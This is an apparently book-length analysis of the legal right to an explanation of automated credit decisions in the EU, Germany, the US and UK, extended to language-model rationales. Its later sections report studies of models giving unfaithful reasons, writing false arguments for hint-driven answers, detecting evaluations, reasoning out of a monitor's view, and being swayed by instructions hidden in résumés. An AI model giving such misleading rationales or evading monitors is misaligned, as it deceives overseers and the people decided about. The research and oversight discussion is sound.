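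Generous access is of limited use to an evaluator who has too little time. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three outside researchers later investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that these agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

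## Legal standards for explaining an automated decision

Evaluators inside AI companies do not act on behalf of people like Ana, so she has to demand an explanation from the lender herself. The law where she lives determines what counts as a proper reply. European data protection law sets the most developed standard, though it leaves open whether a surrogate can meet it. American credit law requires a shorter and more specific explanation.

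### When European law requires an explanation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's introductory recitals, which are not binding, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

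The three exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract with the person, decisions authorised by law, and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention explanations, but Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask whether an organisation makes such automated decisions about them and, if so, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide the same information without being asked. The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, so lawyers disputed for years whether people had a right to one.

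These rules had a gap when one company calculated a score and another made the decision, because the credit bureau could say it had decided nothing and the bank could say it had merely received the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA (C-634/21). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party relies heavily on that score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

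A presentation by the law firm Schürmann Rosenthal Dreyer (2024) summarises the court's reasons. When a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, a poor score led to refusal in nearly all cases. If only the bank's final step had counted as the decision, companies could have avoided the rules by dividing the work, and people could not have used Article 15(1)(h) to get the extra information from the bureau. Austria's supreme administrative court, the VwGH (2026), applies the same test, asking whether the score played a decisive role in the third party's decision.

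Ana's lender built its own model and lets it decide, so Article 22 directly covers the decision to refuse her. The lender could avoid the article by having an employee make the decision, but only if the employee's involvement was meaningful.

### A telephone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) establishes what the explanation must contain. A mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

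When CK asked how the agency had assessed her, it gave her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". By this explanation, she should have got the contract. In October 2019, an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR, but the city authorities in Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. They considered the agency's answer sufficient, although the agency had told CK nothing more since the ruling.

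CK went back to court, and the judges appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data that the agency had used to calculate her score
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could have used these to check whether the rule she had been given was the real one.

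The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. It reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. An organisation cannot refuse to explain its system because the system is complicated.

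For a case like CK's, the court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation. The court also required Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the score it had given CK differed from the one that led to the refusal.

The ruling thus requires an explanation to describe the black box accurately and to be usable by the person who asked for it, but it does less to ensure that person can verify it. The Austrian judges had asked whether CK must receive enough information to do so. The CJEU replied that she could check the accuracy of her own data under the general right of access, but it did not require the agency to give her the expert's list of scores.

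The CJEU gave more guidance on trade secrets. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant receives. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. A claim of secrecy brings in an overseer who can see more than the applicant, but it may also delay the applicant's case. The CJEU ruled more than five years after CK had first won, and sent her case back to Vienna.

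### Whether a surrogate describes what was "actually applied"

The judgment does not mention surrogates, but on a strict reading no surrogate could satisfy it, because the lender would be describing a different model from the one it used to refuse Ana. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* similarly contrasts decision trees, where a lender can trace the path from an applicant's details to the outcome, with models whose reasoning is too complex to trace, for which LIME and Shapley values are used.

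The strict reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the judgment. The CJEU rejected both the bare formula and the full list of steps as explanations, so any acceptable explanation of a complicated model has to leave something out. A simplified account can still be true, and it should be judged by whether each statement in it holds for the model that made the decision.

By that standard, some explanations of Ana's refusal would pass and others would fail. The surrogate tree with two questions, about income and moving, gives the rule the lender applied. The income surrogate agrees with the model in 94% of cases but gives a reason that played no part in her refusal. A counterfactual has the best chance of passing, because the lender can test it by running her application through the real model again without the move.

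Attributions are more difficult. A linear surrogate's weight for income ranged from +0.2 to +0.9, depending on the cases used to fit it, and the lender applied none of these weights. The lender could truthfully say that the model considers income, but it has no single true figure for how much weight the model gives it.

Before the ruling, the court's advocate general, who advises it independently, proposed a more demanding test. According to AlgoSoc (2024), he thought people should be able to verify objectively that the method and criteria are consistent with the result and causally linked to it. The court agreed with him that there is a right to an explanation but did not repeat this wording. If later courts adopt his test, a surrogate could fail even if its outputs always matched the model's. For example, a surrogate that used a change of address instead of the move would agree with the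 lender's model on all 1,000 applicants, but its explanation would give a cause that had no effect.

A lender can reduce the legal risk by using a surrogate only to suggest an explanation, then testing that explanation on the black-box model itself before sending the letter.

### The Dutch authority's draft guidance

In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on how organisations should meet these duties. It describes two kinds of explanation. A general explanation of the decision process should always be available, usually before the decision. A specific explanation of a particular person's case is due on request. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) says the specific explanation should cover the personal data used, the essential elements of the algorithm (including the weighting of factors and any intermediate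 scores), and how the data relate to the decision.

The authority recommends presenting this in layers, with a short overview first and more detail for people who want it. Organisations normally have one month to respond, or up to three if the case is complex. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reports examples of good and bad wording from the draft. In the bad example, a letter tells an applicant that she "scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1". The preferred version says that the lender rejected the application and that the amount requested influenced the decision most.

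The second version is much easier to read, but the applicant still can't learn from it whether a smaller loan would have been approved, or how the lender decided which factor had the greatest influence. Ana's lender could mislead her with an equally plain sentence about income, based on a surrogate model fitted to all its applicants.

A Finnish case shows how much a counterfactual explanation can reveal. A man whose loan application had been rejected automatically asked why and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. The answer gave him something specific to challenge, and the case led to a wider debate about discrimination by algorithms.

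The draft sorts models by how easily people can explain them. It calls small decision trees and simple regressions "insightful". SHAP, LIME or counterfactuals may make larger models partly transparent, but the authority warns that organisations may need to add more information. It cites an interdisciplinary study which found that none of these techniques yet explains a decision completely enough for the person affected.

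The third group consists of opaque models, and Digital Policy Alert's *Data protection authority closes consultation on guidance on right to explanation* gives large neural networks as an example. According to the authority, no technique explains such models well enough for automated decisions. Before using one, an organisation must therefore establish whether it can meet its duty to explain. This could rule out an opaque model for decisions like Ana's, even if it predicts defaults better than any alternative.

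The draft also rejects asking a language model to explain its own decision because, according to the authority, the model cannot evaluate its own parameters or training. For example, if a model says the square root of 9 is 3 and adds that 3 times 3 is 9, it has supported its answer without describing how it produced it.

The consultation closed on 26 May 2026. According to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the authority planned to publish its guidance later that year. Draft guidance does not bind a court, but under the GDPR itself the authority can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching people's rights.

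### SCHUFA in the German courts

German courts have had to decide who must prove that a score affected a decision. In 2023, four people asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their scores. SCHUFA sent them tables of scores, rating levels and probabilities, with a reference to further information online. In 2025, a regional appeal court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weighting of the most important factors.

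Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned those rulings on 21 October 2026. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026) explains that the Dresden court had not established whether the scores had significantly influenced anybody's decision about a contract. Without that influence, a score is not an automated decision under the CJEU's 2023 ruling, and the person scored has no right to the deeper explanation. Someone who is only curious about her score can still ask what data SCHUFA holds about her, but she cannot use Article 15(1)(h) to demand to know how that data is weighted.

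The claimant has to prove that her score had a decisive influence on a company's decision, which would be difficult for a person who cannot see how the company reached it. The court therefore requires her to show only that SCHUFA sent her score to the company and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court then presumes the decisive influence.

SCHUFA can rebut this presumption, as *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026) notes. It might show that the bank refused the applicant under a rule that did not involve the score. This division of the work is sensible because the applicant has the refusal letter and can find out when SCHUFA sent the score, while SCHUFA is better placed to investigate how the bank used it.

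The federal court sent the four cases back to Dresden. It also found that SCHUFA's 2023 answers were inadequate if the claimants had a right to a fuller explanation. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that SCHUFA welcomed the judgment as confirming its practice on central points, but the court had also made it easier for rejected applicants to claim an explanation.

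A month later, on 20 November 2026, section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act began requiring anyone who creates certain scores to disclose how they did so. The text in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) covers credit bureaus' scores that include information about debts. It also covers scores that a company creates to decide whether to enter into a contract with someone, so it would apply to the lender's model if Ana lived in Germany.

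On request, the company must disclose:

- the personal data and criteria it used
- the relative weighting of the categories and individual criteria that most influenced the score
- how meaningful the particular score is
- the scores it created and who received them.

It must keep this information for a year. People can also contest a decision based on the score, give their point of view and have a human decide. The duty to disclose applies even without a refusal, so a person could ask about her score before applying for a loan.

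The duty to disclose weights is easier to apply to a table of points than to a boosted or layered model, which has no single weight for each feature. A company using such a model would probably have to calculate attributions or fit a surrogate to produce the required weights. The text does not name a method or a minimum fidelity, so courts may have to decide whether a company can choose whichever method it prefers.

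Besides requiring an explanation, Section 37a limits which data a score may use. It bans the use of age, sex, names, data from social networks, payments into and out of bank accounts, and address data. The company must disclose the remaining data it uses and show, under a scientifically recognised statistical method, that they are relevant to the prediction.

The ban on address data could decide Ana's case. A record that she moved in the past year probably comes from her address history, but the act does not define what "address data" covers. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026) raises the same uncertainty about a feature that measures how long someone has lived at an address. If the ban covers such features, the lender's rule is unlawful even if it predicts defaults well. Ana would still need a truthful explanation to learn that the lender had used such a feature.

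### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the act's Annex III, which includes most credit scoring. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

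This right is broader than the GDPR's in one respect, because it can cover a decision even if a person makes the final choice. An applicant could therefore use Article 86 if a loan officer studied her AI score and then refused her. But the article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it would add little for Ana, whose refusal was fully automated.

It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind until December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, which suggests that its date did not change. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the same chapter as the postponed duties, so the delay may affect it too. Unless a court or the European Commission settles the question sooner,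 an applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone before December 2027.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates ten explanation methods to find which ones suit the act. Each method is rated from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as how well an explanation avoids irrelevant features and whether it stays the same after small changes to the input. ChatGPT proposed initial ratings, and the researchers revised all of them after reviewing the literature. A legal expert among the researchers determined which properties each article of the act requires.

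For Article 86, they combined the ratings in three groups:

overall score = (faithfulness + robustness + sparsity) / 3

Faithfulness is the average rating for including no irrelevant features and missing no relevant ones. Robustness combines stability with resistance to manipulation, which counts half as much as stability because the article is interpreted as requiring it only partly. Sparsity means using few features. Each rating is divided by 5, so the highest possible score is 1.

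LIME, for example, received 2 for both parts of faithfulness, 1 for both parts of robustness and 3 for sparsity. Its group scores are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, and the average is 0.40. The table shows the results of the same formula for six methods, based on their published ratings.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Sparsity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
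| RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to build rules | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE, which produces counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Surrogate decision tree | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP's lead depends on its perfect score for faithfulness, which seems too generous. Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP was close to random guessing at telling which way to change a feature. If its two faithfulness ratings were 3 instead of 5, its overall score would fall to 0.67, level with the counterfactual method and slightly below Anchors. Sovrano and colleagues found that the ranking stayed the same when they changed the legal weights, but this test could not detect a mistake in the ratings themselves.

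A method's average rating is also a poor guide to the quality of a particular explanation. The surrogate tree for Ana's lender is perfectly faithful, although trees score only 0.46 in general. Sovrano and colleagues likewise say that their scores do not prove legal compliance and should be used only to identify promising methods. A company could reasonably use the table to decide what to try first, but an overseer should still check the resulting explanation against the model.

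### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For about half a century, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to a statement of specific reasons, and Regulation B sets out the details. A lender generally must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, it must either state the reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them.

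The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Under Regulation B, a lender cannot simply refer to its internal policies or tell the applicant that she failed to reach the required score. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. This resembles the CJEU's requirement to describe the procedure "actually applied", though the American notice can be much shorter. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

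For scoring systems, the commentary offers two ways to select the reasons. The lender can identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing mark. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results. Choosing between the two comparisons is like choosing a reference population for Shapley values, but in Ana's case both would identify the move. Her income was high enough, and most applicants, including everyone the lender approved, had not moved.

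The lender could therefore write "length of residence", a phrase in the regulation's sample form. It would not have to explain how or why Ana's short residence counted against her. She would learn from the notice which fact to ask about, but not that she would have got the loan if she hadn't moved. The notice also would not justify the rule. German law might prohibit using the same fact as an input.

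In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders cannot use a model if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also said that choosing the closest item from the sample form is not enough if that item does not reflect the real reason. Circulars are guidance, which an agency can withdraw more easily than a regulation, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B and would remain if the circulars were withdrawn.

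A lender that sent Ana the income surrogate's answer, "income insufficient", would violate this duty even if it had calculated the answer with a standard method. But she would have trouble discovering the violation, because "insufficient" is vague enough that someone earning 34,000 might well believe it.

Rules on automated decisions start in California, Colorado and Connecticut in 2027. California's apply to businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in significant decisions, including lending. A consumer can ask about the technology's purpose and logic, and how the business used its output in her case. But California's privacy law exempts personal data covered by the federal financial privacy law, which includes much of what a lender collects from a loan applicant. Ana may therefore learn more from the federal credit notice than from the newer state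 rules.

### The United Kingdom after 2025

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and changed the rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement on a wider range of legal grounds. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health records.

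A lender that automatically refuses Ana must still give her information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. She keeps the right to ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts can take *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* into account but are not bound by it, so a lender could argue that it need not fully explain the procedure "actually applied". That argument would be hard to reconcile with the right to contest, because Ana cannot contest a refusal effectively if the lender gives her the wrong reason for it.

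### What Ana would be owed

| Where Ana applies | What the lender owes her | What may remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| EU, under the GDPR | An intelligible account, on request, of how the model actually used her data, and a chance to contest the refusal before a person | Whether the account is true, since she has no right to test the model |
| Germany, since 20 November 2026 | In addition, the criteria and the most important weights, how meaningful her score is, and who received it | How the lender calculated the weights, and whether it may use a recent move at all |
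| EU, under Article 86 | The model's role and the main elements of the decision, where the GDPR does not already provide this | Whether she can use the right before December 2027 |
| United States | The specific principal reasons, which would have to include the length of her residence | Why it counted against her, and whether she would otherwise have got the loan |
| United Kingdom | Information about the decision and its logic, and a chance to contest it before a person | How closely British courts will follow the CJEU |

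Under the GDPR, the most useful reply to a rejected loan applicant would probably be "We refused you because you had moved in the past year. With the same income and no move, we would have approved you." A notice under American law could be as short as "length of residence". Both would be true, but only the first would let the applicant know that she would have got the loan if she had not moved.

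If Ana suspected the reply was false, she could complain to a data protection authority in the EU. Article 58 of the GDPR entitles the authority to obtain all the information it needs from the lender. The authority could then have her application run again without the move.

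## Language models that explain their own decisions

So far Ana's lender has used a model that returns a single word, so any reasons had to come from a surrogate or from repeated queries. A language model generates text, so it can produce both a decision and a reason for it. Suppose the lender switches to a language model and gives it Ana's application and some lending instructions. The model outputs a refusal and a written reason, which is that an income of 34,000 is too low. This text is a rationale, and the lender can paste it into a letter without building a surrogate.

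### A reason with no fitting step

A surrogate may be wrong about Ana, but it is fitted to the black box's outputs, and anyone with query access can measure how closely it matches them. The deciding model writes a rationale in ordinary words, and no step in that process compares the words with the computation behind the decision. Language models are trained to produce text that resembles what people write and that graders approve of. Letters refusing loans often cite low income, so a model is likely to write "income too low" after a refusal, whatever caused the refusal.

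It also matters whether the model writes its decision or its reasons first. A language model writes one short piece of text at a time, each depending on everything before it. If the model writes "refuse" and then a reason, the reason cannot have affected the decision. If it first writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, the decision can depend on that reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from AI companies, nonprofits and the British government, calls this a unique opportunity for safety, because overseers can read the reasoning for signs of an intent to misbehave. But the model also processes the whole application, so its decision can depend on Ana's move even if the move never appears in the reasoning.

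### Changing an input and comparing the reasons

A rationale is faithful if it reports what actually influenced the decision. Nobody can tell this from the text alone, so researchers change an input and check whether the decision and the stated reason change together. Suppose the lender's language model happens to follow the same rule as the old model. A regulator who altered Ana's application might get these replies:

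| Application | Decision | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Income 34,000, recently moved (Ana) | Refuse | Income too low |
| Income 60,000, recently moved | Refuse | Income too low |
| Income 34,000, not moved | Approve | Income sufficient |

If income were the reason, a large enough rise should have got Ana the loan, but the second row makes that doubtful. The third row is worse for the lender because the only change is Ana's move, yet the model's explanation now describes the same income as sufficient and omits the move.

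Real tests need more than three queries, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The hiring audit described below ran every résumé 20 times for this reason. A regulator would therefore compare how often the model rejects each version of the application.

Researchers can also alter the written reasoning, for example by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and see whether the final answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) found that the written reasoning strongly affected models' answers on some tasks and had little effect on others. This test can show that the reasoning affected the answer, but it can't show whether the reasoning left out other factors that also affected it.

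### How often models mention what influenced them

Turpin and colleagues reported the best-known early failure of such explanations in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, they gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. This made the models choose A more often on new questions, but the models systematically left the pattern out of their step-by-step arguments. Across 13 tasks, cues of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

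Anthropic ran a similar test in April 2025 on two models trained to reason at length before answering. Researchers added hints to test questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers instead of disclosing that they had used the hints.

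If a lender's model mentioned the move as rarely as Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned its hints, about 45 of the 60 people refused for moving would get a letter that left it out. The true figure for a lender could be much better or worse, because a hint in a test question is very different from a line in a loan application, and both models are now old.

Counting mentions may also be too strict. In July 2026, according to Exame, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test passed other measures of faithfulness. In Ana's case, a rationale about "limited stability" might well reflect her move, in which case a regulator who searched only for "moved" would wrongly count it as unfaithful. The strict test is more useful to Ana herself, because she could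 not tell from "limited stability" which fact to dispute.

Some experiments measure whether an overseer does better when it can read a model's reasoning. Exame describes tests in which reading the reasoning exposed problems that the overseer missed when it saw only the model's actions. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found the opposite in a simulated security task. AISI used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to review records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations with only the record of actions, and 51% when it also had the full reasoning.

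This result should be read with some caution because OpenAI's published account gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the drop. A plausible explanation may have made a violation look acceptable. AISI also points to the risk that models from the same family share blind spots. It could do little to avoid this because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models. AISI said the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. A regulator that had to read a lender's rationales with the lender's software would have the same problem.

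A test can also fail because the model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. In a study from November 2026, OpenAI examined how often six of its models wrote that they suspected an evaluation. According to Exame, the rate ranged from 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, and from 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions OpenAI analysed from real use of its coding tool. Writing down a suspicion does not prove that the model acted on it. Still, a regulator would be wise to send altered copies of real applications through the lender's normal channel, so that they look like the model's other inputs.

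### Whether an account composed afterwards is evidence

*Follow the Norm* argues that rationales are useful to an overseer even if models write them after deciding. The paper treats the AI system as a proxy actor, a stand-in whose text overseers can examine as an account of the decision. It acknowledges evidence that rationales may not reflect what happened inside the model. Drawing on Bovens's definition of accountability, it replies that an overseer judges the explanation it receives, not processes it cannot observe.

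The experiments behind this argument used three fairly small language models. The researchers trained one copy of each on rules of thumb about fairness and cheating, taken from a data set built partly from Reddit discussions, and another copy on reversed, self-interested versions of those rules. They then gave the models 100 dilemmas. In some, the model acted as a personnel administrator who finds that an unqualified favourite got a job ahead of a qualified candidate.

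Two researchers classified samples of the rationales without knowing which version had written them. For LLaMA, 85% of the rationales from the copy with reversed rules gave self-interested reasons, such as protecting a reputation. The original model cited rules or professional limits in 40% of cases and moral principles in another 40%, leaving about 20% that gave self-interested reasons. Each percentage rests on about 20 rationales, but the difference is too large to put down to chance. An overseer could learn something from the rationales that the decisions alone would not reveal, because two systems can conceal the same fact and give quite different reasons.

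The same experiments also give an overseer grounds to distrust a model's rationales. When the researchers added an instruction to value honesty and fairness, every LLaMA rationale they classified cited moral principles, including those from the copy with reversed rules. The opposite instruction made the original model give self-interested reasons 85% of the time. Whoever writes the instructions, in Ana's case the lender, can therefore largely determine what kind of reason the model gives.

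*Follow the Norm* also tries to trace rationales back to the training data, with mixed results. For words chosen in advance, frequencies in the training texts and the outputs correlated at 0.76 to 0.90. But the phrases that best distinguished the two kinds of training text ranked in roughly the reverse order in the outputs, with a correlation of about −0.7. The two kinds of text also differed considerably in length and vocabulary, so an auditor could not yet rely on a rationale's wording to identify its source.

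The opposing view is that an explanation unconnected to what caused a decision cannot support a judgment about that decision. Babic and Cohen object that a surrogate model's explanation can look like a reason without having played any part in the decision. Their objection applies at least as strongly to an explanation that a language model writes after it has decided.

Ana's refusal shows where each view is right. If the regulator accepts the rationale as the account it must judge, it will probably close the case, as it might have after a false answer from a surrogate. The opposing view is right that this verdict would be wrong, because the regulator would be approving a decision the lender never made. Bovens's definition doesn't support the verdict either, because it lets the overseer challenge the information as well as the conduct. That power would be pointless if a false account counted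 as much as a true one.

The false rationale can still be useful to the regulator. If the lender has kept all its rationales, the regulator can compare Ana's with those of approved applicants who also earn about 34,000. If those rationales list that income as sufficient, the lender has contradicted itself, and the regulator knows which applications to rerun. Once the lender sends Ana her rationale, the lender is also responsible for the claim about her income, and can't excuse a false claim by pointing out that a model wrote it.

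It is more reasonable to treat a rationale as good evidence of the justification the lender offers, but only as a claim to test when the question is what caused the refusal. The opposing view would also go too far if it rejected every rationale produced without a fitting step, because such a rationale can be true. If the model had written that it refused Ana because of her move, that would have been true, and rerunning her application without the move would have confirmed it.

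Testing matters most when the rationale is well written. *Follow the Norm* warns that a clear, consistent justification of a harmful action is harder to contest than a vague one, because contradictions alert the reader. After training on the reversed rules, 63.4% of LLaMA's answers went against the accepted norm but were consistent with the rule they stated, compared with 8.3% for the original model.

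### An audit of language models in hiring

Employers use language models to screen job applications, and a rejected candidate may want to know whether the stated reason matches her résumé. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four openly available models on 14 jobs in India, in fields from software to surgery. For each job they wrote a résumé that met every requirement, then made 14 variants by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones, for 210 résumés in all. Fifteen domain experts judged pairs of résumés, and about 80% of their judgments agreed with the intended order.

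Roy and colleagues knew exactly what they had changed, so they could see whether the models' judgments changed with it. The table shows the share of the 14 jobs in which a model's judgment became less favourable after they removed three required qualifications.

| Model | Yes-or-no decision | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 36% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14% | 100% |
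| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% | 100% |

A model may give a candidate a lower score for missing qualifications and still shortlist them. For a software job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé no longer met three of the requirements, but the model shortlisted every version every time. A score that a model gives as the reason for its decision may therefore have little effect on that decision.

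The models also filled in a checklist, marking each qualification as present, absent or unclear. This is close to a rationale, because it gives grounds for accepting or rejecting the candidate. All four models reliably noticed when qualifications were added, but they noticed the removal of required qualifications less consistently, from 26% of the time for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An employer that relied on MiniMax-M3's checklist would often record evidence that was no longer in the résumé.

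Some influences on the models' decisions, such as the order of the résumés, had nothing to do with qualifications. When comparing two résumés, all four models picked the stronger one more often if it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time when it came first. If a candidate lost because of this order, she would not learn that from a rationale about her skills.

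In a second study, Roy and colleagues checked the stated reasons while someone tried to interfere with the decision. In some tests, the candidate hid instructions in the résumé. In others, a user without the necessary authority told the model to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist the candidate. The models complied with these users about 65% of the time when the employer's instructions set no limits on what users could change. Explicit permission rules reduced this to 6%, and marking the user's text so the model could tell it apart from the employer's instructions reduced it further, to about 1%.

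Roy and colleagues then examined 2,191 cases in which the model's ordinary decision was the opposite of what the interfering person wanted. They compared the reasons the model gave with and without the interference:

| Decision after the interference | Cases | New problem in the justification |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 93 | 93 (100%) |
| Unchanged | 2,098 | 8 (0.4%) |

In one reversed case, the model changed a requirement from "not met" to "met" although the résumé was the same. In another, it reversed the decision but still gave reasons for the original one. The 100% figure is less surprising given that neither the résumé nor anyone's authority had changed, so an accurate assessment could hardly have supported the new decision. The 0.4% figure is more encouraging because it suggests that the reasons usually stayed stable when the decision did. However, it counts only new problems, so it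 excludes mistakes the model made both with and without the interference.

Roy and colleagues call this property fidelity, but they define it more narrowly, as a justification's consistency with the résumé, the screening rules and the permissions in force. They say their audit does not establish whether a justification reflects the model's internal computation.

A reviewer who compared the rationale for refusing Ana with her file might find nothing wrong. Her application gives an income of 34,000, and calling that too low is consistent with refusing her. The reviewer would find a problem only if the lender had written down a minimum income of 30,000. The comparison is still worth making, because it takes little effort and catches reasons that contradict the record.

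### Reasoning that stays inside the model

Rationales would become less useful if models could do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report for AISI that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, working this way, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while models tested earlier solved only problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

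Weighing a loan application is probably much easier than solving a 40-minute competition problem, so a model could decide without writing out its reasoning, then write a few sentences for the file. The lender might also influence those sentences. 凤凰网 reports that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving a specified subject out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. A lender that told its model never to mention address history would need it to comply for only a paragraph. AISI tested explicit instructions and has no figures on how often this happens in real use, but an overseer should ask to see the instructions as well as the rationale.

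Another approach is to translate the model's internal activity into text. While a language model processes an application, its intermediate results take the form of long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two further copies of the model to describe them. The first copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a description in words. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training adjusts both so that

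reconstructor(verbaliser(h)) ≈ h

Unlike a rationale, the description is fitted to the model's internals. If it left out most of the information in the activation, the reconstructor would have trouble recovering the activation. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* reports that the descriptions were uninformative early in training and improved as the reconstructions did.

The tie is still indirect because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note, training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. Training could in principle lead the two copies to use wording that helps the reconstructor but misleads a human reader. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods. Using the technique to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although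 the model had not written this.

The method can also reveal facts about a user, such as gender or occupation, that a model has inferred from context. If the descriptions showed that the lender's model had inferred Ana's gender from her application, a regulator would have good reason to test for discrimination. This would not prove discrimination, because a model can represent a fact without using it in the decision.

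Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. In Lindsey's view, this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly.

Such methods also require white-box access, which a lender may not have if it rents its language model from another company. The lender could give Ana the rationale, but only the supplier could translate the activations behind it, so a regulator would need powers over the supplier too.

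## Interpretable models, testing, guarantees and records

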